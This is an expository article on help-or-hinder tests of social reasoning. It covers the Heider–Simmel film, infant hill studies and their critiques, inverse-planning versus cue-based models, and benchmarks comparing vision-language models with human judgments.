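# Testing machine social reasoning against human judgments of helping and hindering

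## What help-and-hinder tests ask of infants, adults and machines

A help-or-hinder test shows an observer a short scene of two agents and asks whether one is helping or hindering the other. The agents are usually plain, such as triangles and circles moving about a screen or wooden shapes with plastic eyes. Psychologists have shown such scenes to adults and, with a different question, to babies too young to speak. Since at least 2009, artificial intelligence researchers have also given them to computer models, often scoring a model by how closely its answers match people's. Researchers credit a model that does well with some grasp of social behaviour, but they disagree about how much credit it deserves. The disagreement goes back to two experiments on people, one with adults in 1944 and one with infants in 2007.

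### A film of moving shapes

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film about two and a half minutes long, made by photographing cardboard cut-outs as they were moved little by little on a lit glass plate. It contains a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The large triangle hits the small one until it stops moving, then follows the disc into the rectangle and chases it from corner to corner. The small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and together they shut the large triangle in. The large triangle eventually gets out, chases them twice round the rectangle, loses them and breaks the walls. Words like "chases" are already an interpretation, but Heider and Simmel thought a purely geometrical account would be too complicated to follow.

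The first group, 34 women, was asked only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The exception used almost entirely geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end. A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons and gave very similar answers to ten questions. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or similar, 33 said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection, and half told some version of a plot in which two men fight over a woman.

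A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still saw human action, but their stories varied widely. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner and the disc has come to kill him. The reversed film shows the same shapes moving along the same paths, so viewers' interpretations must depend a good deal on the order of events. Heider and Simmel concluded more generally that nobody can tell a motive from a single movement. A disc that enters a house may be hiding, looking for something or being pushed, and viewers decide which from what the other shapes do before, during and after.

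They also said they were not interested in whether the viewers were correct. The film has no answer key, so a new viewer's answers can only be compared with what other viewers agreed on.

### The hill study

More than sixty years later, *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) applied the idea to babies of six and ten months. Babies cannot write down a story or answer a question about the large triangle's character, so the experiment needed a simpler plot and a response that babies can make. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the procedure in detail.

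The climber, a red wooden circle with large eyes, starts at the foot of a hill that has a shallow slope and then a steep one. Its pupils point uphill throughout to show where it wants to go. It moves easily up the shallow slope to a landing, wiggles, and then tries the steep slope twice, getting a third of the way up and then two thirds, and coming back down each time. It slows as it climbs and speeds up as it falls, as if struggling against gravity. In a helping event, another character comes in from below on the third attempt and bumps the climber up twice, to the top, where the climber bounces for several seconds as if pleased. In a hindering event, a different character comes in from above on the third attempt and bumps the climber down twice, after which the climber rolls end over end to the bottom. The helper and hinderer were usually a blue square and a yellow triangle, and the experimenters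 swapped the roles between infants so that a preference for blue or for triangles could not explain the result.

The two events alternate until the infant loses interest, meaning that its looking time has fallen to a preset level. Psychologists call this habituation. When Hamlin ran the hill videos again for the 2015 paper, the events stopped once an infant had looked for less than half as long over three consecutive events as over the first three, or after fourteen events. The main measure was the manual choice that followed. An experimenter who did not know which character had done what held out a board with both characters on it, about thirty centimetres apart, and asked "Who do you like?" while the parent's eyes stayed shut. The infant's choice was the first character it touched, provided that it had been looking at that character just before.

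In the 2007 study, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies chose at random, a result of 12 out of 12 would occur once in 4,096 experiments, and 14 or more out of 16 about once in 480. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but 28 babies is a small sample for a claim about human nature. In further comparisons, infants preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, which suggests that they were drawn to the helper and put off by the hinderer.

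Infants might simply prefer whatever pushes things upward. To test this, the team showed new groups of infants a red circular block without eyes, which never moved by itself. One character pushed it smoothly up the hill and another pushed it smoothly down. The block had no goal, so neither character helped or hindered it, and the infants chose the two pushers equally often. This control addresses upward motion but not the other differences between the original events. The climber had bounced after being helped and never after being hindered, while the block did not bounce at all. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed a rival explanation based on such cues. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2024), a 37-laboratory replication, found that 49.34% of infants chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance.

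Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded from their result that infants judge individuals by how they behave towards others, and suggested that this capacity may be a foundation for moral thought. Later infant studies added other scenarios, including one in which a character tries to open a box and another in which a character tries to recover a ball.

### Recognising a hinderer and disliking one

Social evaluation, a term in the 2007 paper's title, means liking or disliking an agent because of how it treated someone else. A help-or-hinder label is different: it is an observer's judgment of whether one agent is helping or hindering another. To justify that label, the observer needs goal inference, which means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. For example, pushing a circle uphill helps it only if it was trying to get up.

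Goal inference is one part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points out that the term is ambiguous. Some researchers use it to mean only that people attribute mental states, which is trivially true of adults. Others use it for the hypothesis that people do so with something like a theory of how minds drive action, reasoning backwards from an action to the mental states behind it.

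Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film could recognise that a character was hindering another and still judge it favourably. In one scene, the small triangle and the disc shut the door on the large triangle, which tries to get out and fails. The small triangle is plainly hindering it, and in the first group every viewer except the one who described the film in geometrical terms reported that the large triangle was shut in and trying to escape. Yet 17 of the 36 viewers in the second group described the small triangle with words such as "heroic", "brave" or "defiant", and some stories made it the hero. These viewers liked the small triangle because they disliked the large one.

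A baby might know which character hindered the climber and not care, in which case its reaches would look random. Or it might reach for the helper because it enjoyed the bouncing, with no idea that anyone had helped. So the manual choice tests evaluation, and it tests recognition only if we assume that the evaluation depends on recognizing who helped. A machine test normally asks for the label directly and doesn't measure whether the machine likes either character.

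### What to score a machine against

The most common standard is the labels that adults give. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, combined the 1944 film and the hill study in one machine test. They made clips of a large and a small agent moving through a maze and asked 20 adults, after each clip, whether the large agent was heading for a flower, heading for a tree, helping the small agent or hindering it. As with Heider and Simmel, the standard was what people saw in the clips, so the target was the adults' average answers, weighted by how confident they were. The more closely a model's probabilities correlated with those answers, the better it did.

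Researchers apply the same standard to current systems. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on animations of triangles. These models are large neural networks that take images or video and text and answer in text. Each model described what happened, and a panel of other language models rated the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles. On clips in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives another, the nine models averaged 2.31, and all of them scored below the 4.3 average of typical adults in an earlier study. The format may explain some of the gap, since the models saw sixteen still frames in a grid, whereas people watch a film.

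Machines can also be compared with infants, but the tests must be adapted because a model has no counterpart to an infant's reach. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, adapted methods from infant research and had models predict how plausible an agent's next behaviour is. Infant researchers measure the same thing by timing how long a baby looks at an unexpected event. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (2024) is also based on infant research. Infants have had little time to learn social conventions, so a machine that matches them might have the foundations right. However, the standard is only as reliable as the infant findings behind it.

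Some tests use known goals, which are the goals that an animation's designers gave its agents, as opposed to the goals that viewers attribute to them. Computer simulation makes these available. In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024) assigned goals to simulated people in a household, generated their behaviour from those goals, and asked models whether one person was trying to help another, trying to hinder, or indifferent. The paper cites the 2007 infant study as a source for these categories. It also shows why the footage alone may not determine the right label. If Alice's actions keep Bob from his goal, Alice may be hindering Bob, or may be trying to help while mistaken about what Bob wants, and the footage can be identical in both cases. *MuMA-ToM* therefore includes the missing information in the question. In one example, Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet that does not contain the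 magazine he is after. "Hindering" is the right answer only because the question stipulates that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet.

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared adults' labels with known goals and relations in 100 animations of two shapes pushing objects around under simulated physics. Two hundred adults judged what each shape was trying to do and whether the pair were friendly, neutral or adversarial. The researchers measured the adults' consistency by split-half reliability, dividing the raters at random into two halves a thousand times and correlating the halves' average answers. The correlation was 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the adults' answers matched the known goals only 78% of the time and the known relations 89% of the time.

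In a separate check with other viewers, Ying and colleagues found that the most common answer to each animation matched the known goal 97% of the time and the known relation 99% of the time, so the earlier figures do not mean that the crowd was wrong about a fifth of the goals. Most of the errors probably come from minorities of viewers, and these minorities are stable enough to appear in both halves of the sample. A model therefore cannot get full marks against both the known goals and the adults' spread of answers, because matching the spread exactly means reproducing the adults' mistakes.

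### What agreement might show

If a machine meets the usual standard by labeling scenes as people do, including the hard ones, what have we learned about how it reasons?

One view is that agreement with human judgments across enough varied scenes is evidence of reasoning about goals. Ullman and colleagues argued on this basis for a model that uses inverse planning, which means it infers the goals that would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Defenders of cue-based models reply that distance, motion and other visible features can produce the same labels without any representation of goals, much as Scarf and colleagues hold that bouncing can produce the infants' choices. Others hold that having a theory of mind requires only matching people's answers. Hu and colleagues call this standard behaviour matching and distinguish it from computation matching, which also requires the machine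 to reach its answers by the same kind of process as people.

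## The view that agreement reveals reasoning about goals

Chris Baker, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that people must work out what each agent wants in order to tell helping from hindering. Movement alone isn't enough, because a push up a hill looks the same whether or not the agent being pushed wants to reach the top. The researchers wrote a model that infers goals explicitly, by inverse planning, and took its agreement with people's labels as evidence that people do something similar.

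In *On the Nature and Origin of Intuitive Theories*, Ullman (2015) describes a mother who slaps her child's hand as it reaches for a hot stove, and a brother who slaps it as it reaches for a new toy. An observer who recorded only the slap could not tell the protective act from the selfish one. Opposite movements can also both be helpful, since a person can help someone through a gap by coming closer to push them or by backing off to clear the way. Ullman accepts that people use visual cues such as shrinking distance, and thinks these may quickly narrow down the possibilities. But he doubts that any list of cues would be enough, because each new kind of situation could need a new cue.

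*Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) tested the idea on chasing and fleeing. Twenty people watched 56 short animations of a red dot and a green dot, described in the instructions as intelligent aliens, moving in a maze whose wall had gaps. They judged whether each dot was approaching or avoiding the other, or answered that they couldn't tell. In three of the seven layouts the dots followed the same paths and only the gaps differed, so the cue-based model, which used only whether the dots got closer, gave the same answer for all three. People's answers changed, and the planning model's shifted in the same way. In one of these layouts, where the dots moved towards each other, people were unsure what the red dot was doing. When the gap was on the other side of the maze, they thought it was probably approaching. A fleeing dot may have to run towards its pursuer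 if the only way out lies in that direction, but not if the way out is behind the fleeing dot.

A chaser only needs to know where the other agent is, but a helper needs to know what that agent wants. The next year, the group extended the model to helping and hindering.

### Helping as a reward

In the 2009 model, each agent solves a Markov decision problem, a standard mathematical description of planning. The problem consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for taking each action in each state. In the maze, a state is the positions of both agents and any boulder, and the actions are moving in one of four directions or staying put. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Ullman and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of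 0.99 per step, so a reward ten steps away is worth about 90% of an immediate one. A computer can then calculate the value of each action, which is the total reward, minus penalties, that the agent can expect if it takes that action and plans well afterwards.

The smaller of the two agents, Small, wants either a flower or a tree. Its reward is greatest on the object and may extend to nearby squares, decreasing linearly with walking distance. For instance, with a peak of 1 and a reach of 2.5 squares, Small gets 0.6 at one square away, 0.2 at two squares and nothing farther away. Each move subtracts 1 from Small's reward, and staying put subtracts 0.1.

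The larger agent, Large, may also want the flower or the tree. Or it may have a social goal, in which case its reward depends on Small's:

Large's reward = ρ × (Small's expected reward) − (cost of Large's action)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how much Large cares about Small. It is positive for a helper, so whatever is good for Small is good for Large, and negative for a hinderer, so the same planning leads Large to obstruct Small. Small's expected reward is an average over what Small is likely to do, so Large needs a model of how Small plans. Small does not model Large's planning and instead treats other agents as moving at random, with a preference for actions that take little effort.

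Ullman calls the idea behind the formula the Principle of Sympathy: to help someone, adopt their goal as your own. The formula does not mention pushing, boulders or distance between the agents. Ullman imagines a Martian trying to learn good manners from an endless list of rules, such as giving water to a friend who wants water and soda to a friend who wants soda. If the Martian can plan, the principle could replace the whole list.

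Agents in the model sometimes choose badly. The probability that an agent takes an action is proportional to exp(β × value), a formula called the softmax rule. If β is zero, the agent acts at random, and as β grows, it takes the best action more often. Ullman and colleagues set β to 2, following earlier work, which makes an action worth 0.7 more than another about four times as likely.

So far the calculation runs from goals to actions. An observer sees the actions and wants to know the goals, and Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

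P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Once the observer has seen the actions, the probability of a goal is proportional to how likely an agent with that goal was to act that way, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand. The model starts with equal probabilities for Large's four possible goals (flower, tree, help and hinder). It then works out how an agent with each goal would plan, and raises the probability of the goals that would have made Large's actions likely.

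### Inferring help from a push

Suppose that Small can expect a reward of 0.9 if Large pushes it towards its goal, 0.5 if Large leaves it alone and 0.1 if Large pushes it away. Let ρ be 4 for a helper and −4 for a hinderer. These rewards are invented, and the example covers only one step to keep the arithmetic short, whereas the model also adds up later rewards. A push towards the goal is worth 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6 to Large if Large is a helper, and −4 × 0.9 − 1 = −4.6 if Large is a hinderer. The softmax rule turns these values into probabilities.

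| Large's action | Value to a helper | Probability if helping | Value to a hinderer | Probability if hindering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push Small towards its goal | 2.6 | 0.80 | −4.6 | 0.001 |
| Stay put | 1.9 | 0.20 | −2.1 | 0.20 |
| Push Small away from its goal | −0.6 | 0.001 | −1.4 | 0.80 |

If the observer starts out thinking that helping and hindering are equally likely, seeing one push towards the goal raises the probability of helping to about 99.8%. Staying put is not evidence either way, because in this example a helper and a hinderer stay put equally often.

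This assumes that the observer knows what Small wants. Usually the observer has to infer that too, from Small's movements. Suppose the flower and the tree lie in opposite directions, so a push towards one is a push away from the other. Suppose also that Small's movements so far make it 90% likely that Small wants the flower. If Large then pushes Small towards the flower, the push is only about 90% likely to be help, since Small may want the tree. If Small had not yet moved and was equally likely to want either object, the observer could learn nothing from the push about whether Large was helping.

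When Small is almost at its goal, it can expect 0.95 if Large pushes it and 0.9 if Large leaves it alone. Pushing is then worth 4 × 0.95 − 1 = 2.8 to a helper, and staying put is worth 4 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 3.5. The helper prefers to stay put and pushes only about one time in five, because a push would gain Small very little and require Large to move.

In scenario 5 of the 2009 animations, Small is trying to enter the room with the flower. Large comes up from below, pushes Small one step towards the flower from the entrance, and then goes to the tree. The 20 adults who judged the animations took the push as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not. The main alternative explanation was that Large had wanted the tree all along and Small was in its way. A helper would push only a fifth of the time, so if an agent heading for the tree would take that route half the time, the probability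 that Large was helping rather than heading for the tree would be only about 28% after the push.

Assuming a more devoted helper would not remove the disagreement. With the rewards in this example, ρ would have to exceed 18 before pushing was worth more than staying put, and Ullman and colleagues considered values only up to 9. It seems that people do not weigh the effort of a small favour this way, or that they simply see a push in the right direction as help. A cue-based model could easily explain the second possibility.

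### The maze experiment

The adults judged 96 clips from 24 animations of 16 frames each. Ullman and colleagues showed each animation in full and also stopped it at three points, chosen to fall before and after revealing moves.

Large's moves always succeeded, and it could push both Small and the boulder, which appeared in half the scenarios. Small's moves failed about 40% of the time, but it squeezed in the direction it was trying to move, so viewers could see what it was attempting even when the move failed. Large could help by pushing Small, moving the boulder out of Small's path or getting out of the way. In one scenario, Large moved the boulder off Small's shortest route to the flower, and once Small had entered the room, Large pushed Small onto the flower and left it there.

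The researchers compared the planning model with a cue-based model that used ten measurements. Two were how far Large had just moved and how much that differed from its previous step. Four were Large's distances from the flower and the tree and the change in each. Two were Large's distance from Small and the change in that distance, and the last two were Small's distances from the flower and the tree. The researchers used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the adults' average answers. The table shows how closely each model's probabilities correlated with those answers.

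| Judgment about Large | Inverse planning | Ten-cue model |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| It wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| It wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| It is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| It is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Whether its goal is social or an object | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whether a social goal is to help or to hinder | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Across all four goals, the models look about equally good. The cue-based model did better on the flower and the tree, probably because Large always took the shortest path when it wanted one of them, so the shrinking distance revealed its goal. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) describes a similar pattern in experiments with a single agent. A rule based only on the agent's last movement matched people's answers well when the agent took the shortest path to a fixed goal, but it did much worse than inverse planning when their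 predictions differed.

The cue-based model had much more trouble telling help from hindrance. In many clips, people were confident that Large was helping or confident that it was hindering, while the model gave the two roughly equal probabilities. Squaring the correlations in the last row shows that inverse planning accounts for about 53% of the variation in people's answers to that question, and the ten cues for about 19%.

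Scenario 6 shows how this happens. Large passes over both the flower and the tree, so at first either could be its goal. Then it steps off the object that Small is trying to reach and blocks the way. After this step, people's judgments and the planning model's output both shifted strongly towards hindering. The cue-based model's output also moved towards hindering, but eight frames later it still did not clearly favor hindering over helping.

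After adults had seen a whole animation, the planning model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the cue-based model. The planning model and the adults favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios. In the remaining scenario, both gave nearly equal weight to hindering and wanting the flower.

Ullman and colleagues also tested whether the cues would transfer to different scenes. When they fitted the cue-based model only to scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, the correlation fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, it was 0.36. The planning model had no weights to refit, and Ullman reports that it did equally well on both kinds of scenario.

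### Why fit and transfer count as evidence

A close fit alone is weak evidence about how people reach their answers, because a regression with enough weights can reproduce almost any set of average answers, whether or not people use anything like its cues. The inverse-planning researchers therefore rely on both fit and transfer.

Their model uses a single definition of helping, not adjusted separately for pushes, boulders and stepping aside. From that definition and the layout of the maze, it predicts which of these acts people will call helping and most of the larger shifts in their opinions as a scene unfolds. If people had learned to recognise each kind of help separately, as a visual pattern, it would be a surprising coincidence for all their answers to follow from one definition. The simpler explanation is that people, like the model, judge an act by what it does for the other agent's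 goal.

The conclusion is about what people represent and does not specify how the brain does the calculation. Ullman borrows a distinction from the vision researchers David Marr and Tomaso Poggio between the task a system performs and the procedure it uses. He treats Bayesian models of this kind as descriptions of the task. On that reading, people treat goals as the causes of actions and use them to explain what they see, which still contradicts the cue-based view.

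The same reasoning applies to a machine whose inner workings nobody understands. If it labels scenes the way people do, including scenes quite unlike those it learned from, an ability to reason about goals would explain its success better than a store of visual patterns. Matching people only on familiar scenes would not support that explanation.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The cue-based model in the 2009 experiment was a weak alternative. Ullman and colleagues suggest a simple cue that infants might use to recognize helping: one agent moves another in the direction the other was last moving on its own. The model's ten measurements omit this cue. They include Small's distance from the flower and the tree, but not whether that distance has just shrunk or whether Large was pushing at the time. Without these cues, the model was likely to do poorly at telling help from hindrance. Adding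 them would probably improve its answers about pushes, but it would need something else to handle boulders.

The transfer test is also not decisive, because the regression was fitted to so little data. A regression that chooses among four goals using ten measurements needs at least thirty weights. Half the scenarios had a boulder, so the researchers were fitting these weights to about 48 clips, many of them shorter versions of others. A regression fitted to so few clips will fit their accidental features too, even if it uses the right cues. Ullman and colleagues attribute the failure partly to this overfitting, which they argue is to be expected from models with many free weights. The experiment cannot rule out that a cue-based model fitted to thousands of varied scenes would transfer much better.

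Ullman and colleagues also adjusted the planning model. They averaged its predictions over a range of values for how much Large cares about Small, how rewarding the flower and the tree are, and how far their rewards spread, choosing ranges that fitted their animations well. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, a 2023 paper that uses the model to predict how audiences will read an animation, describes the 2009 set-up as "tuned to match human intuitions". This is a much milder adjustment than fitting thirty weights to people's answers, but it means that the planning model was not tested in the same way as its rival. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have had to choose the ranges using only the scenarios without boulders and then test the model on the others.

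The sample was also small. Twenty people supplied all the answers, and the 96 clips came from only 24 animations, so they are not 96 independent tests. The gap between 0.83 and 0.77 could easily be due to the particular scenes the researchers made. The gap between 0.73 and 0.44 is harder to dismiss, and the result does not depend on that one experiment.

*Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) tested the 2009 model on new videos. Twelve people watched ten videos of two robots moving watering cans around a grid and estimated how strongly one robot wanted to help or hinder the other. The 2009 model's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.81, compared with 0.23 for a more recent cue-based model. This supports the original finding with new raters and a different competing model. However, a planning model generated the robots' movements, using a social reward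 much like the one in the 2009 formula. Inverse planning should do well when the agents are planners of the kind it assumes, but it is less clear how well it would do on movements generated another way.

### Simplified minds in a simple maze

The 2009 model also allows only one level of reasoning about other agents. Large can predict Small's plans, but Small does not consider whether Large is trying to help. Tejwani and colleagues added a second level to their own model, so that a robot can recognise help or obstruction and change its plans accordingly. In one of their videos, a yellow robot wants to water the tree and a red robot is bringing it the can. With one level, the yellow robot follows the red one around, but with two it works out where the red robot is heading and meets it there. The two-level model's estimates correlated with people's at 0.89, so the missing level made the 2009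 model less accurate, but not by much.

The 2009 approach did much worse on some other kinds of social behaviour. A companion paper, *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), tested it on 72 videos of cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange, again made with the researchers' own planning model. It identified cooperation 76% of the time and conflict 78%, compared with 46% and 43% for a cue-based model. But it identified competition and coercion less than 30% of the time, and exchange only 20%. Its reward formula has a single number for how one agent feels about another, so it cannot represent "I will help you if you help me". Agreement on help-or-hinder labels can therefore be evidence of reasoning about goals without being evidence of a general understanding of social behaviour.

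The model also simplifies by assuming that every agent knows the whole maze and that Large knows what Small wants. The experiment's instructions told the adult participants about the first assumption. Because of the second, the model cannot represent a helper who is mistaken about what Small wants, so its agreement with people does not show how they judge such a helper. The model also leaves out momentum and friction, which a later model called SIMPLE adds.

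People may also depart from ideal planning in ways that the maze was too simple to reveal. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) examined settings where an agent has many possible plans for reaching the same goal. Full inverse planning matched people less well than a version with a built-in bias concerning how predictable a plan is, and unlike the biased version, it got worse as the tasks became more complex. The biased version still infers goals by inverting a planner, so this result doesn't support the view that people rely on visual cues instead. It does suggest that people's reasoning about goals is rougher than the formula implies, and that a close match in a small maze may not hold in a more complicated setting.

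*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reports that the model that best fits people's judgments about everyday situations includes costs that depend on the relationship between the two people, as well as the usual goal value and physical effort. Within it, a language model supplies the details that matter in a particular situation, and a probabilistic model draws the inferences. This greatly widens the range of scenes that inverse planning can handle. But Ullman's complaint about cues, that each new kind of situation may need another one, now applies to some extent to planning models too, since exchange and coercion needed new reward formulas and relationships needed new costs. Planning models still have the advantage that a new term combines with everything else in the model, whereas a new cue needs a fresh set of weights.

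### Other ways to reach the same answers

Even a perfect match with inverse planning would not show how people reach their answers. Baker concedes that two other mechanisms would produce similar inferences in the group's experiments. People might have watched enough behaviour to know which actions usually go with which goals, without reasoning about plans. Or they might imagine themselves in the agent's position and ask which goals would make them act in the same way.

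Baker thinks that unfamiliar situations could separate these possibilities. Someone who relies on remembered patterns should become unsure when a scene is unlike anything they have seen, but someone who reasons about plans can still work out what a sensible agent would do. Baker also cites evidence collected by the psychologist Rebecca Saxe that people expect others to behave more rationally than they really do. This counts against the idea that people predict an agent's actions by imagining themselves in its place, because their predictions should then contain the errors they make in their own decisions.

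Baker also doubts that anyone could learn the patterns by observation alone, at least for complicated combinations of beliefs and desires, because it would take so much data. That doubt is reasonable for adults and even more so for babies, but it is much weaker for a vision-language model, whose developers can train it on far more text and images than any person will ever see. Agreement with human raters is good evidence that such a model reasons about goals only if the scenes differ from its training material in ways that would make remembered patterns fail. Testers cannot easily be sure of this when the training set is so large.

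## The view that visual cues can explain the same answers

The ten-cue model of 2009 used a poorly chosen set of cues and matched human judgments less well than inverse planning did. Defenders of the cue-based view have since looked for better cues. A cue can explain a help-or-hinder answer only if it differs between helping and hindering and an observer can respond to it without knowing what anyone wants. In the infant hill study, the obvious candidate is the climber's bounce.

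### The bounce at the top of the hill

In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Damian Scarf and colleagues at the University of Otago identified two conspicuous events in the 2007 videos. The climber collides with another character whether it is helped or hindered, but the bounce follows only helping. They proposed that infants dislike the collision and like the bounce, and that the bounce makes the stronger impression. On this account, infants find the helper attractive because it appears with the bounce, and the hinderer unattractive because it appears only with a collision.

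To test whether the collision affected infants' choices, Scarf and colleagues removed the bounce and let eight ten-month-olds choose between the helper and a neutral character. The neutral character had travelled the same path up the hill without touching the climber. Seven infants chose the neutral character, but if infants like helpers, they should have chosen the helper.

To test whether the bounce affected infants' choices, the team showed the hill events to three groups of 16 ten-month-olds. When the climber bounced only at the top, after the helper had pushed it up, 12 of the 16 infants chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, eight chose each character. If the infants had judged the characters by what they did to the climber, all three groups should have preferred the helper.

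These groups were small, and Scarf and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, none of the preferences reaches the 5% threshold. The comparison between groups is more convincing, because 12 of 16 infants chose the helper when the bounce followed helping, compared with 4 of 16 when it followed hindering. A difference that large would occur by chance in only about one in eighty experiments.

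Moving the bounce probably did change what infants chose in these displays, but they may still have been responding to goals, because a bounce can look like pleasure. An infant who sees the climber bounce at the bottom of the hill might conclude that it wanted to be there, which would make the character that pushed it down the helper. This reading is more plausible if the climber gave few other signs of what it wanted, and the reply was based on that point.

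### Where the climber was looking

Hamlin listed three ways in which Scarf and colleagues' climber differed from the original. Its pupils were loose, so they often pointed down the hill, while the original's always pointed up. It moved up and down at the same high speed, so it did not seem to struggle or fall. On the last attempt, it kept rising between the helper's bumps, as though it could climb unaided, and started down before the hinderer touched it, as though it had decided to descend. If infants could not tell that this climber wanted to reach the top, they had no reason to see anyone as helping it.

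Hamlin first showed both teams' videos to infants between 6 and 11 months old. In both sets the climber bounced after being helped but not after being hindered, so the bouncing account predicts that infants will prefer the helper in both. Infants who saw the original videos mostly chose the helper, but those who saw the Scarf videos did not. A bounce is therefore not enough to make infants choose the helper. The experiment cannot show what else they needed, because the two sets also differed in gaze, speed, pushing and characters. Only one version of the Scarf videos was available, in which a red triangle always helped and a yellow square always hindered.

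For a second experiment, Hamlin filmed new videos in which the climber tried to get up the hill with the original pattern of speed and pushing. One group saw a climber that looked uphill and never bounced, while the other saw a climber that had loose pupils and bounced after the helper pushed it up. The table gives the choices from both papers.

| Videos | Climber's pupils | When the climber bounced | Infants who chose the helper |
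|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues, first group | Loose | After helping | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues, second group | Loose | After hindering | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues, third group | Loose | After both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, original 2007 videos | Uphill | After helping | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, Scarf videos | Loose | After helping | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin, new videos | Uphill | Never | 19 of 25 |
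| Hamlin, new videos | Loose | After helping | 12 of 25 |

The main problem for Scarf and colleagues' account is that 19 infants chose a helper when there was no bounce, although the account predicts no preference in that case. Another problem is that infants showed no clear preference when the loose-eyed climber bounced after being helped. Across the two papers, 33 of the 65 infants who saw this chose the helper, about what chance would give.

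The evidence that the climber's gaze affected infants' choices is weaker. In the new videos, 19 of 25 infants chose the helper when the climber looked uphill, and 12 of 25 did when it did not. Hamlin's chi-square test gives a 4% probability of a difference that large arising by chance, but an exact test of the same counts gives about 8%.

No condition in the table showed infants a climber that looked uphill and bounced only after the hinderer had pushed it down. With such a climber, infants should choose the helper if they evaluate characters by their effect on the climber's goal, and the hinderer if they are drawn to bouncing. The 37-laboratory replication did not test this, because its videos left out the bouncing.

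Hamlin's reply does not rule out visual cues in general, since the direction of a character's eyes is also a visible feature. Infants might simply like whoever moves the climber in the direction it is looking. To rule this out, experimenters would have to change the climber's goal while keeping its gaze and movements the same, perhaps by first showing infants what it usually goes for. Together, the two papers are strong evidence against one particular cue, but they leave open whether infants understood the uphill gaze as a sign of a goal or merely responded to the match between gaze and movement.

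### A network that labels scenes without planning

A computer model can also learn the kind of associations Scarf and colleagues had in mind. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* (Malik and Isik, 2023) cites a network that Benton and Lapan used to reproduce infants' evaluations. The network learned links between agents and actions, which left open how a system could get such information from what it sees. Malik and Isik built their own model, SocialGNN, to try to answer that question for adults' judgments.

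Malik and Isik had reasons to think that people rely heavily on visual information to judge social interactions. People spot interacting pairs quickly in a crowded display, and turning a picture of such a pair upside down disrupts recognition, as it does with faces. Interacting pairs also activate some brain areas that are separate from those that respond when people think about beliefs. Malik and Isik use "visual" to mean features such as who is near whom, who is touching what and how each is moving, rather than raw pixels.

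SocialGNN is a graph neural network, so it represents a scene as items, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. Malik and Isik used it on PHASE, the collection of animated shapes that Ying and colleagues also took their test scenes from. Each frame has four nodes, for two agents and two objects. Each node records the item's position, velocity, angle and size, and whether it is an agent or an object. An edge connects two nodes if their items are touching. The model also receives the positions of the walls and four landmarks.

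For every edge, the network combines the features of the two touching items into a short list of numbers, using the same learned weights for all edges. A long short-term memory unit processes these lists frame by frame and keeps a running summary. After the last frame, a simple classifier uses the summary to label the interaction as friendly, neutral or adversarial. The model never proposes a goal or computes what an agent with that goal would do.

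At least ten people rated each animation, and Malik and Isik used the most common answer as the correct label for training. They chose these labels over the designers' because raters often saw friendliness or hostility where the designers had assigned neutral goals. For example, two agents who both happen to want the blue ball at the green landmark look like a team. The three labels are also broader than help and hinder, since two agents fighting over a ball count as adversarial even if neither set out to obstruct the other.

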